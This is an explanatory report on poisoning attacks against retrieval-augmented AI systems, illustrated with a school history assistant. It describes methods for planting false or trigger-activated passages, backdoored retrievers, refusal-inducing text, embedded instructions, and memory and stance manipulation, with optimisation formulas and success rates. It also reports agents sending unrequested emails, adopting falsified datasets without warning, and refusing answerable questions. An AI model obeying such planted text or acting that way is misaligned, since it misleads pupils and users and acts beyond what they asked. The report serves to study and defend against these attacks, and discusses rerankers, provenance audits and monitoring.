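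- **Varied wording.** When GPT-4 rephrased the questions, the ASR fell only to 87%. An attacker does not have to guess exactly how a pupil will put the question.

The attack is also hard to notice. Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that they had not targeted. Black-box planted passages appeared in the results for 0.3% of these questions and changed none of the answers. An operator who tests the assistant's accuracy with general questions would probably see nothing wrong.

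These tests used models that are now old: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Vicuna. Each question had one short factual answer, and a program counted the attack as a success whenever the false answer appeared in the output. When the researchers read the answers themselves, they put the success rate against GPT-4 at 92% rather than the program's 97%. The gap between the two counts could be wider for an open-ended question such as what caused the famine, because an answer might mention the false cause only to dismiss it, or list it among several true ones.

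### How one passage can be enough

An attacker who plants five passages per question can expect them to outnumber the passages that support the correct answer. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that for most of the 50 Natural Questions queries they examined, fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer. With only one planted passage per question, PoisonedRAG's black-box attack success rate was between 52% and 69% on four GPT models. The retriever still found the planted passage for 99% of questions, so almost all the failures came from the generation condition.

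(F1 is misleading when there is only one planted passage. Even if it always reaches the top five, precision cannot exceed one in five, which limits F1 to 0.33. A low F1 in a paper on single-passage attacks may therefore mean perfect retrieval.)

Their own attack, CorruptRAG, also uses one passage but succeeded on 85–97% of the same questions. The passage acknowledges the correct answer, calls the sources that give it outdated, and presents the false answer as the latest finding. This gives the model a reason to discount the genuine passages, which a PoisonedRAG passage only contradicts. Each genuine passage with the correct answer then looks like another example of the outdated view, which would explain why CorruptRAG's ASR hardly changed when the researchers raised *k* from 5 to 30. When they added more correct material to the context, PoisonedRAG's ASR fell from 69% to 14%, but that of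 the simpler CorruptRAG version fell only from 97% to 80%.

This is hard to fix because operators want the model to prefer a corrected edition to the one it replaced, and historians do revise their accounts. A genuine passage about a new estimate of famine deaths would also name the old figure and explain why it no longer holds. The wording doesn't reliably distinguish a genuine passage from a planted one, so the operator has to know where the passage came from.

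*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AuthChain, an attack designed to help a single passage overcome two further obstacles, the agreement of the other passages and the model's own knowledge. The passage covers every person, place and relationship in the question, so that it contains all the evidence needed to support the false answer. It also claims the backing of a suitable institution and gives a recent date. Across six models, the average attack success rate was 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS MARCO (a set of Bing queries) and 77.8% on Natural Questions. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, self-contained evidence alone succeeded 64% of the time, signs of authority alone 48%, and the combination 81%.

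Chang and colleagues also tested the signs of authority separately, on 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer correctly without documents. They replaced the correct answer in a genuine document with a false one, then mixed the altered document with correct ones. The figures below are for GPT-4o.

| Share of correct documents in the mix | ASR of the false document | ASR with signs of authority added |
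|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.9% | 55.5% |
| 67% | 7.6% | 43.5% |
| 75% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

Once correct documents made up three quarters of the mix, the model almost never gave the false answer if the false passages lacked signs of authority, but it still gave that answer nearly half the time if they had them. The institution's endorsement was invented, and the model had no evidence for it beyond the passage itself. Anyone who can write a passage can add such a claim to it. An operator who wants the model to consider authority should supply that information from the school's own records of who uploaded each file.

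The researchers also tested whether self-contained evidence could help defend the truth. They rewrote 323 documents that supported correct answers so that each contained the whole chain of evidence. When three quarters of the documents in the mix were false, GPT-4o answered 88.2% of questions correctly with the rewritten documents and 79.7% with the originals. The effect is modest, but a school can use it. A textbook passage that names Ireland, the years and the potato blight is probably harder to displace than one that begins "This disaster" because the software separated it from the previous sentence. Splitting the text more carefully, or adding the chapter title to each passage, would help genuine material compete.

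Earlier conversation may also offer some protection. When Chang and colleagues put three rounds of related dialogue before the target question, AuthChain's attack success rate on GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. They suggest that the earlier turns supplied evidence for the correct answer. The test used one old model and invented dialogues, but a tutoring session is more like that setting than like a single isolated question. Earlier turns could presumably also strengthen the attack if one of the answers had already repeated the falsehood.

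*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas in a passage that tells a story in which invented events overturn the accepted answer and several institutions then endorse the new one. The researchers compared this attack with PoisonedRAG, both versions of CorruptRAG and AuthChain, allowing each attack one passage per question. On four small models (4 to 8 billion parameters), its ASR was 86–91% on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS MARCO. It beat the other attacks in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset and tied in the twelfth.

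These numbers are weak evidence about retrieval. For Natural Questions, the index held only 115–127 genuine passages beside 100 planted ones, so a planted passage had few genuine ones to outrank. In the largest index, with 9,139 genuine passages from MS MARCO, planted passages reached the top five for only 66% of questions. Each figure also comes from a single run, and Lu and colleagues could not guarantee that every attack was tested on the same questions.

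On Natural Questions, a planted passage ranked first for 90% of questions under the PoisonedRAG attack and 47% under ToxicRAG. Yet with Llama 3 8B, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 32% of questions and ToxicRAG on 88%. The comparison is rough because the ranking figures include planted passages meant for other questions, but it suggests that a passage need not rank first as long as it reaches the model and is convincing. An operator who inspects only the top result for a suspicious answer could easily miss the cause.

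The same tests show that an attack success rate means little outside the paper it comes from. Zhang and colleagues reported 89–97% on Natural Questions for the fixed-template version of CorruptRAG. Lu and colleagues got 47–58% for the same version, but they used different models, a different index and a language model to judge success.

### What a reranker changes

The main experiments behind all these attacks sent passages straight from the retriever to the model, but many working systems have a reranker in between. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (ICML 2026), Yang, Liang and colleagues found that adding a reranker made existing attacks much less effective, even though it had not been trained to recognise attacks.

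The researchers used 500 Natural Questions queries with five planted passages each. They first fine-tuned the reranker on 1,000 other questions with clean passages. In the test, the retriever collected 100 candidates, the reranker chose the best five, and Llama 3 8B wrote the answer. They repeated the experiment with two small rerankers, MiniLM and ELECTRA.

| Attack | ASR without a reranker | ASR with MiniLM | ASR with ELECTRA |
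|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten as prose | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| False text without the question | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |
| A direct instruction to the model | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |

According to Yang and colleagues, a passage that opens with the pupil's question scores well with a retriever almost regardless of what follows, but a reranker can detect that the question does not fit the rest of the text. The researchers also added the question to every candidate before reranking, so a planted passage gained nothing from containing it.

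The results in the table fit this account. False text without the question dropped the least, as it had no such advantage to lose. The CorruptRAG template dropped the most, perhaps because it is mainly about which sources are out of date and contains little about the subject. The version in ordinary prose, which resembles a real answer, kept more of its effect.

Switching on just any reranker may not bring the same benefit. The tests combined a reranker, fine-tuning on similar questions and the added question text, and the table does not separate their effects. The retriever also mattered. On HotpotQA with MiniLM, the CorruptRAG template succeeded 10.4% of the time with Contriever as the retriever and 46.0% with ANCE. A reranker can only choose among the candidates it receives, and ANCE may have supplied fewer good ones. The system was also weak, answering only 37.4% of questions correctly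 with MiniLM and no attack.

Two earlier methods had done less well. Zou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG against Self-RAG, in which the model judges the passages it retrieves, and CRAG, which adds a separate component to assess them. The attack still succeeded on 77% and 78% of Natural Questions queries respectively. Both methods check whether a passage is relevant to the query, and planted passages are relevant.

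A reranker makes attacks less successful, but attacks designed to get past it recover much of that loss. It is still worth having, since it improved accuracy on clean data and should stop cruder attempts. It probably does little about honest mistakes, because a teacher's worksheet with a wrong date reads like any other worksheet, much as the false text without the question did.

### Claims that a model can check

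Most of the experiments so far used small or old models and questions with short factual answers. In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) tested newer models (Claude Opus 4 and 4.6, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro) on longer tasks. The tests used security agents, which look for weaknesses in software and can run commands as well as answer questions. The agents drew on a knowledge source of 8,651 write-ups in which people explain how they solved similar problems. The researchers added false write-ups and recorded whether an agent's plan came to depend on a claim found only in them.

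The tasks were 11 practice puzzles and 11 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in real software. In some tests, the researchers gave the false write-up directly to the model. In others, the agent had to find it through an ordinary search, where it often ranked at or near the top of the results. When an attack failed, the agent had usually found and read the false claim but rejected it.

Whether it did so depended largely on whether it had anything to check the claim against. Park and colleagues call the dividing line the verification boundary and distinguish three levels. The last column applies them to the history assistant.

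| Level | What the agent can use to refute the claim | Result in the tests | A similar claim about the famine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-verifiable | Files it has in front of it | Almost always rejected | A wrong date that a textbook passage in the same context contradicts |
| Knowledge-verifiable | What the model learned in training | Depended on the model | A false name for the prime minister of the time |
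| Runtime-dependent | Nothing available; it would have to see how other software behaves when it runs | Adopted by every model tested | A false number of evictions in one village |

More formally, let *S* be the files available to the agent and *K* the model's own knowledge. The level *L* of a claim *c* is then

$$L(c;S,K)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S \text{ can confirm or refute } c\\ 2 & \text{if } S \text{ cannot, but } K \text{ allows a reliable judgement}\\ 3 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

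The level thus depends on the system as well as on the claim. A stronger model has a larger *K*, which moves some claims from level 3 to level 2. For example, an earlier model accepted the false claim about Redis, a widely used database, but Opus 4.6 rejected it and cited specific knowledge of how Redis works. An operator can also move claims to level 1 by adding good sources. If the school scans the parish records, the assistant can check a false number of evictions, provided the right page reaches the top-k along with the false passage.

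The results for real software were similar. Opus 4.6 rejected the false claims about three famous, well-documented vulnerabilities but accepted all seven about recent vulnerabilities that involved behaviour it could not observe. Severity did not explain the difference, because both groups included some of the most serious vulnerabilities on record. When the puzzles had no competing source, the three model families accepted the false claim in all 23 combinations of model and puzzle tested.

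Although the agents had tools, none tried to get more evidence, for example by checking a program's exact version. When Park and colleagues told the agent to separate the claims it could verify from those it could not, it almost never adopted the false claim on five puzzles where it had always done so before. But in those cases it had the program's source code to rely on. If a pupil asked about one village and the assistant had only a single false worksheet, the same instruction might lead it to say that it cannot confirm the number. That is better than repeating the number, but it does not tell the pupil the right one.

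The clean split between levels is partly a product of the method, because Park and colleagues assigned levels to real vulnerabilities partly from the behaviour they observed. The result that models adopt level 3 claims is therefore not an independent finding. If Opus 4.6 had rejected another of the seven claims, that claim might have ended up at level 2, as the one about Redis did. The study also used only one agent design and few tasks. The broader pattern, that models resist a falsehood better when they have evidence against it, is more secure. It fits Jeripity Venkata's finding that models hold to well-known facts better than obscure ones when contradicted, and Chang and colleagues' tests with growing shares of correct documents.

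### Planted data in AI-written research

Recent agents can also search for their own sources. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) gave small research projects to three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 3.1 Pro). The five topics were immigration and fertility in Europe, discrimination in hiring, racial disparities in traffic stops, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of AI tools on motivation. The prompts named a topic but no dataset, so each agent had to find its own data.

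For each topic, the researchers made two altered versions of an existing dataset, using false relationships, invented entries and misleading descriptions. One version contradicted the original finding and the other exaggerated it. An agent could find only one of them in any run. To avoid misleading anyone else, the researchers kept the files in private repositories on four data-sharing sites, including GitHub and Kaggle, and adjusted the sites' responses so that the repositories looked public to the agents. They did 450 runs, covering three agents, five topics, two versions and three prompts, with five repetitions of each combination.

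The agents retrieved the planted data in 84.22% of runs. In 49.56% of all runs, or about 59% of those in which the agent found the planted data, the final write-up presented the false findings without any warning. The agents flagged the manipulation in only 6% of runs. Gemini was fooled this way most often, in 62.0% of its runs, followed by Claude with 55.3% and Codex with 31.3%. The direction of the falsehood made no measurable difference.

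Retrieving the genuine dataset as well did not always help. Some agents that had retrieved both versions criticised the methods of the original and accepted the altered copy. Some also credited the altered copy with strengths that even its misleading description did not claim, such as coming from a preregistered study, in which researchers commit to a plan in advance. This is a reason for caution about simply retrieving more sources. Chang and colleagues found that correct documents reduce the effect of a plain falsehood, but a model that already favours the wrong source may use the comparison to dismiss the right one.

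Prompts that told the agents to look for bias and weigh competing theories lowered the attack's success but did not make the agents any better at noticing manipulation. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the wording mainly changed which data the agents retrieved. If so, the benefit of a careful prompt is partly a matter of luck, because the prompt may steer the search either away from the bad source or towards it.

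The agents in this experiment searched data-sharing sites and analysed whole datasets, whereas an ordinary RAG system reads the top-k passages from an index. The 84.22% rate also depends on how well the planted files ranked in those sites' search results. Success ranged from 35.6% for self-driving cars to 68.9% for AI and motivation, so five other topics might have given a quite different average.

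In a second set of 450 runs, Gyevnár and colleagues compared two remedies. When they told the agent to act as an honest and statistically rigorous scientist, 16.67% of runs ended with a false conclusion and no warning. The other remedy added an audit of each dataset's provenance, in which the agent looked for papers that cited the data and signs that other people had used it, searched for statistical anomalies, compared related datasets and considered whether someone might have planted the data. With the audit, the attacker never fully succeeded and the agents detected the manipulation in 77.33% of runs, although they still used the planted data in 40%. The researchers had altered the data with simple methods, so an attacker who expected an audit might do better.

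The strongest clues were disagreement with related datasets and simple statistical oddities such as impossible values. A false paragraph in a school's knowledge source may contain no statistics, and if it covers local history, there may be no related source to compare it with.

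## Hidden triggers, blocked answers and embedded instructions

The attacks described so far make the assistant give a false answer to a question the attacker chose in advance, and a teacher who knows the subject can spot the error. Under other attacks, the assistant may work normally until a question mentions a particular name, or it may say it has no information on a topic the textbook covers. If it has tools, it may also do something nobody asked for.

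### Triggers in documents

In a trigger attack, the planted passage appears in the results only when the question contains a certain word, name or topic. The rest of the question doesn't matter, so the attacker doesn't have to guess it. In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) did this with one planted passage per trigger. Their triggers were common brand and celebrity names, which users type without knowing that they set off an attack.

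To build the passage, they took ordinary questions *q*₁ to *q*ₙ and added the trigger τ to each. A program then adjusted the wording of the passage *p* to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\sigma\big(E(p),E(q_j)\big)-\sigma\big(E(p),E(q_j\oplus\tau)\big)\Big]$$

Here ⊕ means joining two pieces of text, and *E* and σ are the encoder and similarity measure, as before. *L* is small when the passage lies far from the ordinary questions and close to the same questions with the trigger added. A passage that just repeated the trigger never reached the top results, so the attacker needs a copy of the retriever, or of a similar one, to calculate scores.

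The main experiment used MS MARCO, which has more than 8 million passages, and gave the model the top five passages for each question. One aim was to make the model attack the reputation of whatever the trigger named. Four small models did so for 80–96% of questions containing the trigger, and for none when the knowledge source was clean. Chaudhari and colleagues also tried the attack on ChatRTX without knowing which retriever it used. The planted document ranked first, and the program gave the hostile answer. This demonstration used only one trigger, so it shows that the attack can work on a real product but not how often it does.

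A trigger can also be a whole topic. In *BadRAG*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) collected keywords that people use when discussing a topic and planted 10 passages to cover them all. With the Contriever retriever, a planted passage ranked first for 98.2% of Natural Questions queries containing a keyword and 0.21% of the others. The rate for queries containing a keyword was much lower with other retrievers, at 61.6% for ANCE and 13.9% for DPR.

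Chen, Xiang and colleagues (*AgentPoison*, 2024) attacked three agents that look up stored examples or passages before they act. One planned the movements of a self-driving car, another answered questions from Wikipedia and the third worked with patient records. The researchers planted between 2 and 20 examples for each agent. When the trigger was present, the agents retrieved only planted examples in 81.2% of cases on average. When it was absent, accuracy fell by 0.74% on average.

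Chen and colleagues also report that the attack had its intended final effect, such as a collision, in 62.6% of cases. That figure is harder to interpret because they give no rate for an agent that was not under attack. On the question-answering agent, a rival method filled the results with planted examples only 1.2% of the time and still scored 45.1% on this measure, so ordinary errors probably account for part of the 62.6%. Their triggers were short, specially tuned phrases that someone has to insert into the user's request. Everyday names are the greater concern for a school because pupils will type them anyway.

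Random spot checks are a poor way to find a trigger. If a share *f* of all questions contains it, the probability that *n* randomly chosen test questions include at least one is

$$P=1-(1-f)^n$$

If one question in 500 mentions the trigger, a set of 100 test questions has only an 18% chance of including it, and the operator needs about 1,500 questions for a 95% chance. Even then, somebody has to notice that the answer is wrong. The school would do better to ask about each person, place and event in its syllabus by name. Asking the same question about two neighbouring villages may also help, because the operator can investigate any unexplained difference between the answers.

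### Triggers trained into the retriever

An attacker who supplies the retriever can put the trigger there instead. In *TrojanRAG*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained a retriever on normal pairs of questions and passages, and on extra pairs that matched triggered questions to the attacker's text. They left the language model unchanged and assumed that the attacker would publish the retriever and its knowledge source for others to download.

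The following results are for the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model on Natural Questions. The first row counts exact matches with the attacker's answer, and the second with the correct answer.

| Question | Clean system | Trigger is a rare string | Trigger is an ordinary phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the trigger | 5.0% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| Does not contain it | 42.0% | 39.3% | 43.8% |

Comparing the two systems on ordinary questions would give little reason to reject the compromised one, which did slightly better in one version. Checking the documents may not reveal much either. Passages tuned to rank highly for a trigger often contain strange strings of words, but Cheng and colleagues had a language model write fluent text, since the retriever already associated the trigger with the passages.

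If the trigger is in the retriever, the school would need to both replace the retriever and delete the planted text. If it only deleted the text, the attacker could add new text that the same trigger would find. Replacing only the retriever may also fail, because the false passages may still rank well on ordinary similarity. Xu and colleagues also list an attack that uses a compromised retriever to implant demographic bias.

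Searching several times may not weaken a trigger. Some agents write a new search query in each round but attach the user's original question to it. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) points out that a trigger in that question then reaches the retriever every time.

### Attacks that make the system refuse

Some attackers want the system to give no answer. Xu and colleagues list two such attacks, Blocker and MutedRAG, which plant documents that lead the model to refuse. The usual attack success rate (ASR) would miss both because it counts a refusal as a failed attack.

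Xue and colleagues measured how often models refused to answer when their 10 passages made up 0.04% of the knowledge source. That share implies a source of only about 25,000 passages, far fewer than in the PoisonedRAG experiments. GPT-4 refused 0.01% of ordinary Natural Questions queries and 74.6% of those with a trigger, and its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 19.1%. Claude 3 Opus refused 99.5% of the triggered queries.

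The attack made the retrieved material look private. This worked because the models had learned not to disclose private information. When the planted text only told GPT-4 to disregard the context, GPT-4 refused just 2.4% of the time. Xue and colleagues suggest that Claude refused most often because its developer had aligned it more strongly. These models are old, and newer ones may be better at telling a real privacy concern from a claim in a passage. But the problem is likely to remain, since an attacker can imitate whatever triggers a refusal.

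A refusal is visible but easy to explain away. In the *Phantom* experiments, the four models declined between 7% and 57% of questions about three brands before any attack. Planted text raised this to between 67% and 100%. An operator could put the smallest increase, from 57% to 67%, down to chance. The school therefore needs to know how often its assistant normally refuses, preferably by topic.

The retrieved passages can help explain a refusal. If a pupil asks about evictions and the search finds nothing relevant, the assistant is right to say it has no information. If it says so even though the textbook passage with the answer is in the context, someone should read the other passages, because one of them may be causing the refusal. A refusal attack can also fill every place in the top-k, and the operator would then find the textbook passage just below the cut-off.

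### A few passages for many questions

PoisonedRAG needed planted passages for each question. An attacker who doesn't know what people will ask can instead target a large group of questions. According to Xu and colleagues, 31 of 64 attack papers cover broad attacks of this kind, although their count includes attempts to extract unknown private documents. Only 2 of 56 defence papers address them.

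These attacks are possible because similar questions lie close together in the embedding space, so a passage near the middle of a cluster can rank highly for most of its questions, including ones nobody has asked yet. Xue and colleagues found that an attacker needs far fewer passages after first grouping keywords that similar passages could serve. With this grouping, 10 passages reached the top results for 98.2% of triggered questions. When they instead tuned each passage for all of a topic's keywords at once, 10 passages reached the top results for 29.6% of triggered questions, and 200 passages did so for 71.5%.

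UniC-RAG, an attack described by Tran and colleagues, sorts a sample of questions into clusters and optimises a small set of texts to cover them. Its success depends on how well the sample represents the questions people ask. Questions at a school are fairly predictable, because anyone can read the syllabus. Another attack, AGGD, searches for a passage that ranks highly even for questions on unrelated subjects. In *Glue pizza and eat rocks*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues add deceptive content to open knowledge bases, also aiming to affect more than one question.

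An attacker who targets many questions with one short passage cannot fit a separate false answer to each of them, so the passage has to do something more general, such as cause a refusal, give the model an instruction or push one opinion. The same passage will also keep turning up for questions that have little in common. An operator who logs retrieved passages can look for this by counting how many different questions each one appears for. Glossaries and timelines will also have high counts, so somebody has to read the highest-ranked passages.

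### Instructions in retrieved text

Unlike false evidence, an embedded instruction (the prompt injection described earlier) works only if the model follows it instead of treating it as information.

The possible damage also differs, because a false cause of the famine can spoil an answer about the famine, whereas an instruction can direct the system to do anything it is able to do. Chaudhari and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B access to an email function and planted an instruction to use it. When a question contained the trigger, the model called the function in 64.0% of cases, although the user had not asked for an email. It did so in 54.7% of cases even without the extra text that the researchers had tuned to make it comply. In a separate test on ChatRTX, a planted instruction made the program print the company emails it had retrieved. Such an instruction can do limited harm if the history assistant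 can only write answers, but the risk grows if the school lets it write to parents or open pupils' files.

Newer models still follow some planted instructions. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by planting an instruction in a tool result, such as a document or message. Agents running GPT-5.6-Luna followed it during the same session in 21–25% of runs. The tasks differed too much from those in *Phantom* to show how much models have improved.

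Plain instructions may be easier to keep out than false evidence. The fine-tuned rerankers described earlier stopped nearly all direct instructions, probably because a command to the model has little to do with the pupil's question. But some planted text falls between the two. The passages that made GPT-4 refuse did so with a false claim about the context, which changed the model's behaviour more than an outright command did. Retrieved text can also make a model write harmful material it would otherwise refuse to write. Ni and colleagues warn of the danger to minors when schools use such systems.

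### Knowledge graphs

Some RAG systems search a knowledge graph as well as passages. Software builds the graph by picking out entities in the documents, such as people, places and rules, and recording how they are related. An attacker who can add documents can therefore add false relationships to the graph, and one false relationship may affect the answers to several questions about the same entity.

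A master's thesis by He (2026), *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, compared attacks on the text and on the graph in LightRAG, a system that uses both. The knowledge base contained official UK guidance to building regulations. For each of 150 questions, the attacker tried to replace a required value, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. With five planted passages per question, the text attack succeeded for 33 questions and the graph attack for 22, the opposite of the prediction in the thesis. The difference is too uncertain to show that graphs are safer, but it doesn't support the idea that they are easier to poison.

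These counts include only answers that gave the attacker's value and left out the correct one. Many more answers left out the correct value, about 60% under the text attack and about half under the graph attack. A third attack used fake notices that the rules had been amended. All 18 answers presented the false value as current. Many also quoted the true value as the older requirement, and the scoring program counted those answers as correct, even though a builder who followed them would have used the wrong number.

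The graph also made it harder to keep a document out. In one test, a filter withheld the passages of a genuine amendment because the amendment was not on the approved list. The amendment's wording still reached the model for 14 of the 16 questions that could reveal such a leak. It came through the graph's descriptions of entities and relationships, which did not record their source documents. An operator who deletes a bad file from such a system may therefore also need to rebuild part of the graph. The thesis tested only one system with one language model, so other graph designs may behave differently.

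### Images

A knowledge source can also contain pictures, usually with captions or other text. An attacker can change the picture, the text or the match between them. Xu and colleagues list three attacks on such sources, including *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025).

The history assistant is probably more likely to retrieve a genuine photograph with the wrong caption. A pupil who checks the source will find a real picture of a ruined cottage and may take it as confirmation, although the cottage is in another county and was photographed decades after the famine. Checking the text alone would not reveal the error, because the caption may be plausible.

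### An agent's memory

Some agents save notes from one session and retrieve them in later ones. These notes become part of the system's knowledge source, so text can get in without anyone uploading a file. Yang and colleagues tested five memory systems on sequences of 3 to 35 tasks, such as handling email or payments. They planted one instruction in the first session and did nothing more.

Four of the five memory systems saved the instruction in some form in nearly every run, and the fifth did so in 61%. In 15–46% of runs, depending on the system, the agent followed the instruction in at least one later session, when only its memory could have supplied it. After the researchers tuned the wording for each system, the range rose to 30–71%.

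The instruction also spread, because an agent that acted on it could copy it into new notes. With the untuned wording, among later tasks that retrieved the instruction, 18–40% retrieved a copy written after the first session. Deleting the original note would have left those copies in place. The model may also treat several notes containing the same instruction as an established habit of the user.

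Most of these runs began with an empty memory, which favours the attacker. When Yang and colleagues first stored about 48 harmless conversations in the memory, agents followed the instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks. One memory system stopped the attack completely, but with another the agent still followed the instruction at least once in 45% of runs. If the history assistant kept notes on each pupil, one bad web page could affect lessons long after the page was gone, and only for the pupils whose sessions had included it.

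### Types of attack

The table lists the least access that each attack normally needs. "Write access" means any way of getting text into the knowledge source, including through a public web page.

| Type | Aim | Access needed | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted falsehood | A chosen false answer to a chosen question | Write access | A wrong answer that matches a retrieved passage |
| Trigger in documents | A chosen effect when a word or topic appears | Write access and a copy of the retriever or a similar one | Normal answers except on one name or topic |
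| Trigger in the retriever | The same | Control of the retriever's training, and planted text | The same, but the retrieved text may read naturally |
| Refusal attack | No answer, often on one topic | Write access; a copy of the retriever for a triggered version | Refusals although the source covers the question |
| Universal passages | A general effect on many unknown questions | Write access, usually a copy of the retriever, and a good guess at what users ask | The same passage in the results for very different questions |
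| Embedded instruction | An action or output that the user did not request | Write access; tools make the effect worse | An answer or action unrelated to the question, and a passage that addresses the model |
| Graph poisoning | False relationships that can affect several questions | Write access to documents that feed the graph | A false claim that remains after someone removes the passage |
| Image poisoning | False evidence from a picture or its text | Permission to add or change pictures or captions | A picture that does not show what the answer says |
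| Memory poisoning | A lasting change in an agent's behaviour | Control of something the agent reads once | Odd behaviour in later sessions, with no current document to explain it |

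## Slanting answers through selection, wording and emphasis

An answer can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. The model receives only a few passages, so the retriever determines which true statements reach it, and the wording of those passages affects how the model interprets them.

### One war, two lessons

Suppose a pupil asks the history assistant what happened in the Maji Maji War of 1905–1907, when people in the south of German East Africa (now mostly Tanzania) rose against German rule. The knowledge source has five accurate, relevant passages, and the assistant uses *k* = 3. A teacher then adds headings that resemble pupils' questions to two of the passages, without changing their text. The scores are invented.

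| Passage | Score before | Score after | Top three before | Top three after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. A new governor brings in reforms after the war | 0.84 | 0.84 | Yes | Yes |
| B. Officials force villages to grow cotton | 0.81 | 0.81 | Yes | No |
| C. German troops destroy crops, and famine follows | 0.80 | 0.80 | Yes | No |
| D. Fighters kill missionaries | 0.76 | 0.83 | No | Yes |
| E. African soldiers and some neighbouring peoples fight on the German side | 0.74 | 0.82 | No | Yes |

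Before the change, the pupil learns that people rebelled against forced labour, that the army starved them into submission, and that the government then made some concessions. Afterwards, the pupil learns that rebels murdered missionaries, that many Africans helped to defeat them, and that a new governor improved matters. Both answers include Passage A, but the change makes what looked like a concession look like generosity.

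Neither a fact check nor the attack success rate (ASR) would reveal a problem with either answer. Raising *k* to 5 would help because the model would then read all five passages and, unlike in the famine example, nothing in the source is false. But this works only if the source contains the other side. If a school's only book on the war were a German officer's memoir, the school might get the second lesson at any *k*.

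### How accurate text can mislead

The headings changed which side's passages ranked. How a pupil words a question can have the same effect, even if nobody edits the source. For example, "Why did people fight the Germans?" is closer to passage B, while "How did the Germans restore order?" is closer to E.

Omission can also happen inside a passage. Someone might upload a shortened version of C that describes the destruction of crops as a military measure and stops before the famine. A pupil who follows the citation will find a real text that supports the answer. In a similar example from *Bias Amplification in RAG* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a neutral question about domestic violence retrieves only documents about female victims. The answer may then reinforce a stereotype, even if each document is accurate.

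A model can carry loaded wording into its answer when it summarises a passage and keeps the passage's terms. The colonial government called the events of 1905 a "rebellion", and many later writers called them a "war of resistance". Neither term is a factual error, but a pupil who reads only one of them also picks up a view of who was in the right.

Emotional tone can slant an answer in a similar way. An eyewitness account of starving families and a table of deaths by district can describe the same famine, but the answer will probably feel different depending on which one the model was given. A calm tone can also slant an answer, for example when a source describes a famine in the language of a harvest report. In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish attacks that change an answer's sentiment, such as *BadRAG* and *Phantom*, from attacks that change its position. Xu and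 colleagues list another attack, EmoRAG, among those that steer "affect or stance".

Adding a single sentence that appeals to experts can shift a system's answer. In one comparison, Chen and colleagues left the passages on the favoured side unchanged and added an invented sentence to opposing passages saying that experts considered the claims unreliable. Llama 3's answer moved towards the favoured side on 40% of topics when the aim was support and 27% when it was opposition. When they asked the unaltered system twice, its answer changed on only 6.7% of topics. A worksheet could have a similar effect without saying anything false if it named the professor behind one interpretation and left the other anonymous.

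Finally, a number or qualifier can change the impression a passage gives. Estimates of deaths in the Maji Maji War run from about 75,000 to 300,000, so "at least 75,000" and "as many as 300,000" are both defensible, but a pupil needs both ends of the range. A small edit can also make a slanted passage false. Deleting "some" from passage E, for example, would leave the false statement that the neighbouring peoples fought for the Germans.

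### Moving a system's opinion

Two related studies measured how far an attacker could shift a system's stance. Both used ProCon.org, which collects arguments for and against positions on public issues.

Chen and colleagues chose 30 topics and asked one question about each. They took existing passages that already argued for the side they wanted and added a short string of words to the start of each to make it rank higher. They altered between 3 and 10 passages per topic, and the model read the three highest-ranked passages. They assumed that an attacker could not see inside the retriever, so they trained a copy of it using passages that the system revealed in its answers.

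In *Topic-FlipRAG*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked whole topics. They had GPT-4o write up to 40 questions a curious user might ask about each topic, then removed near-duplicates. Next, they took the five least relevant passages on the side they wanted. A language model listed the points raised in the questions and worked any missing ones into the passages, keeping each passage on its original side and changing at most about a fifth of the text. A short string tuned to a public ranking model then raised the passages' ranking further.

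These limits kept the edited passages close to the originals but did not guarantee that every added phrase was true. The attack still relied mainly on real arguments that ordinary search had ranked low. In one test, the favoured side's share of the top three places rose from 43% to 70%.

When asked whether binge-watching was addictive or relaxing, the system originally discussed both possibilities. After the attack, it emphasized whichever one the researchers had promoted.

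#### What a score of 0.49 means

In both studies, a larger language model labelled each answer as opposing (0), neutral (1) or supporting (2). Both papers call their measure of stance shift "average stance variation", but they calculate it differently. For *M* answers, let *s*ᵢ be the score of answer *i* before the attack and *s*′ᵢ its score afterwards. Let *d* be +1 if the attacker wants support and −1 if they want opposition.

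$$\text{FlippedRAG: }\;\frac{d}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(s'_i-s_i)\qquad\qquad\text{Topic-FlipRAG: }\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}|s'_i-s_i|$$

The *FlippedRAG* measure subtracts shifts in stance in the wrong direction, while the *Topic-FlipRAG* measure counts all shifts as positive. If one of four neutral answers becomes supportive, one becomes opposed and two stay neutral, the first measure gives 0 and the second gives 0.5.

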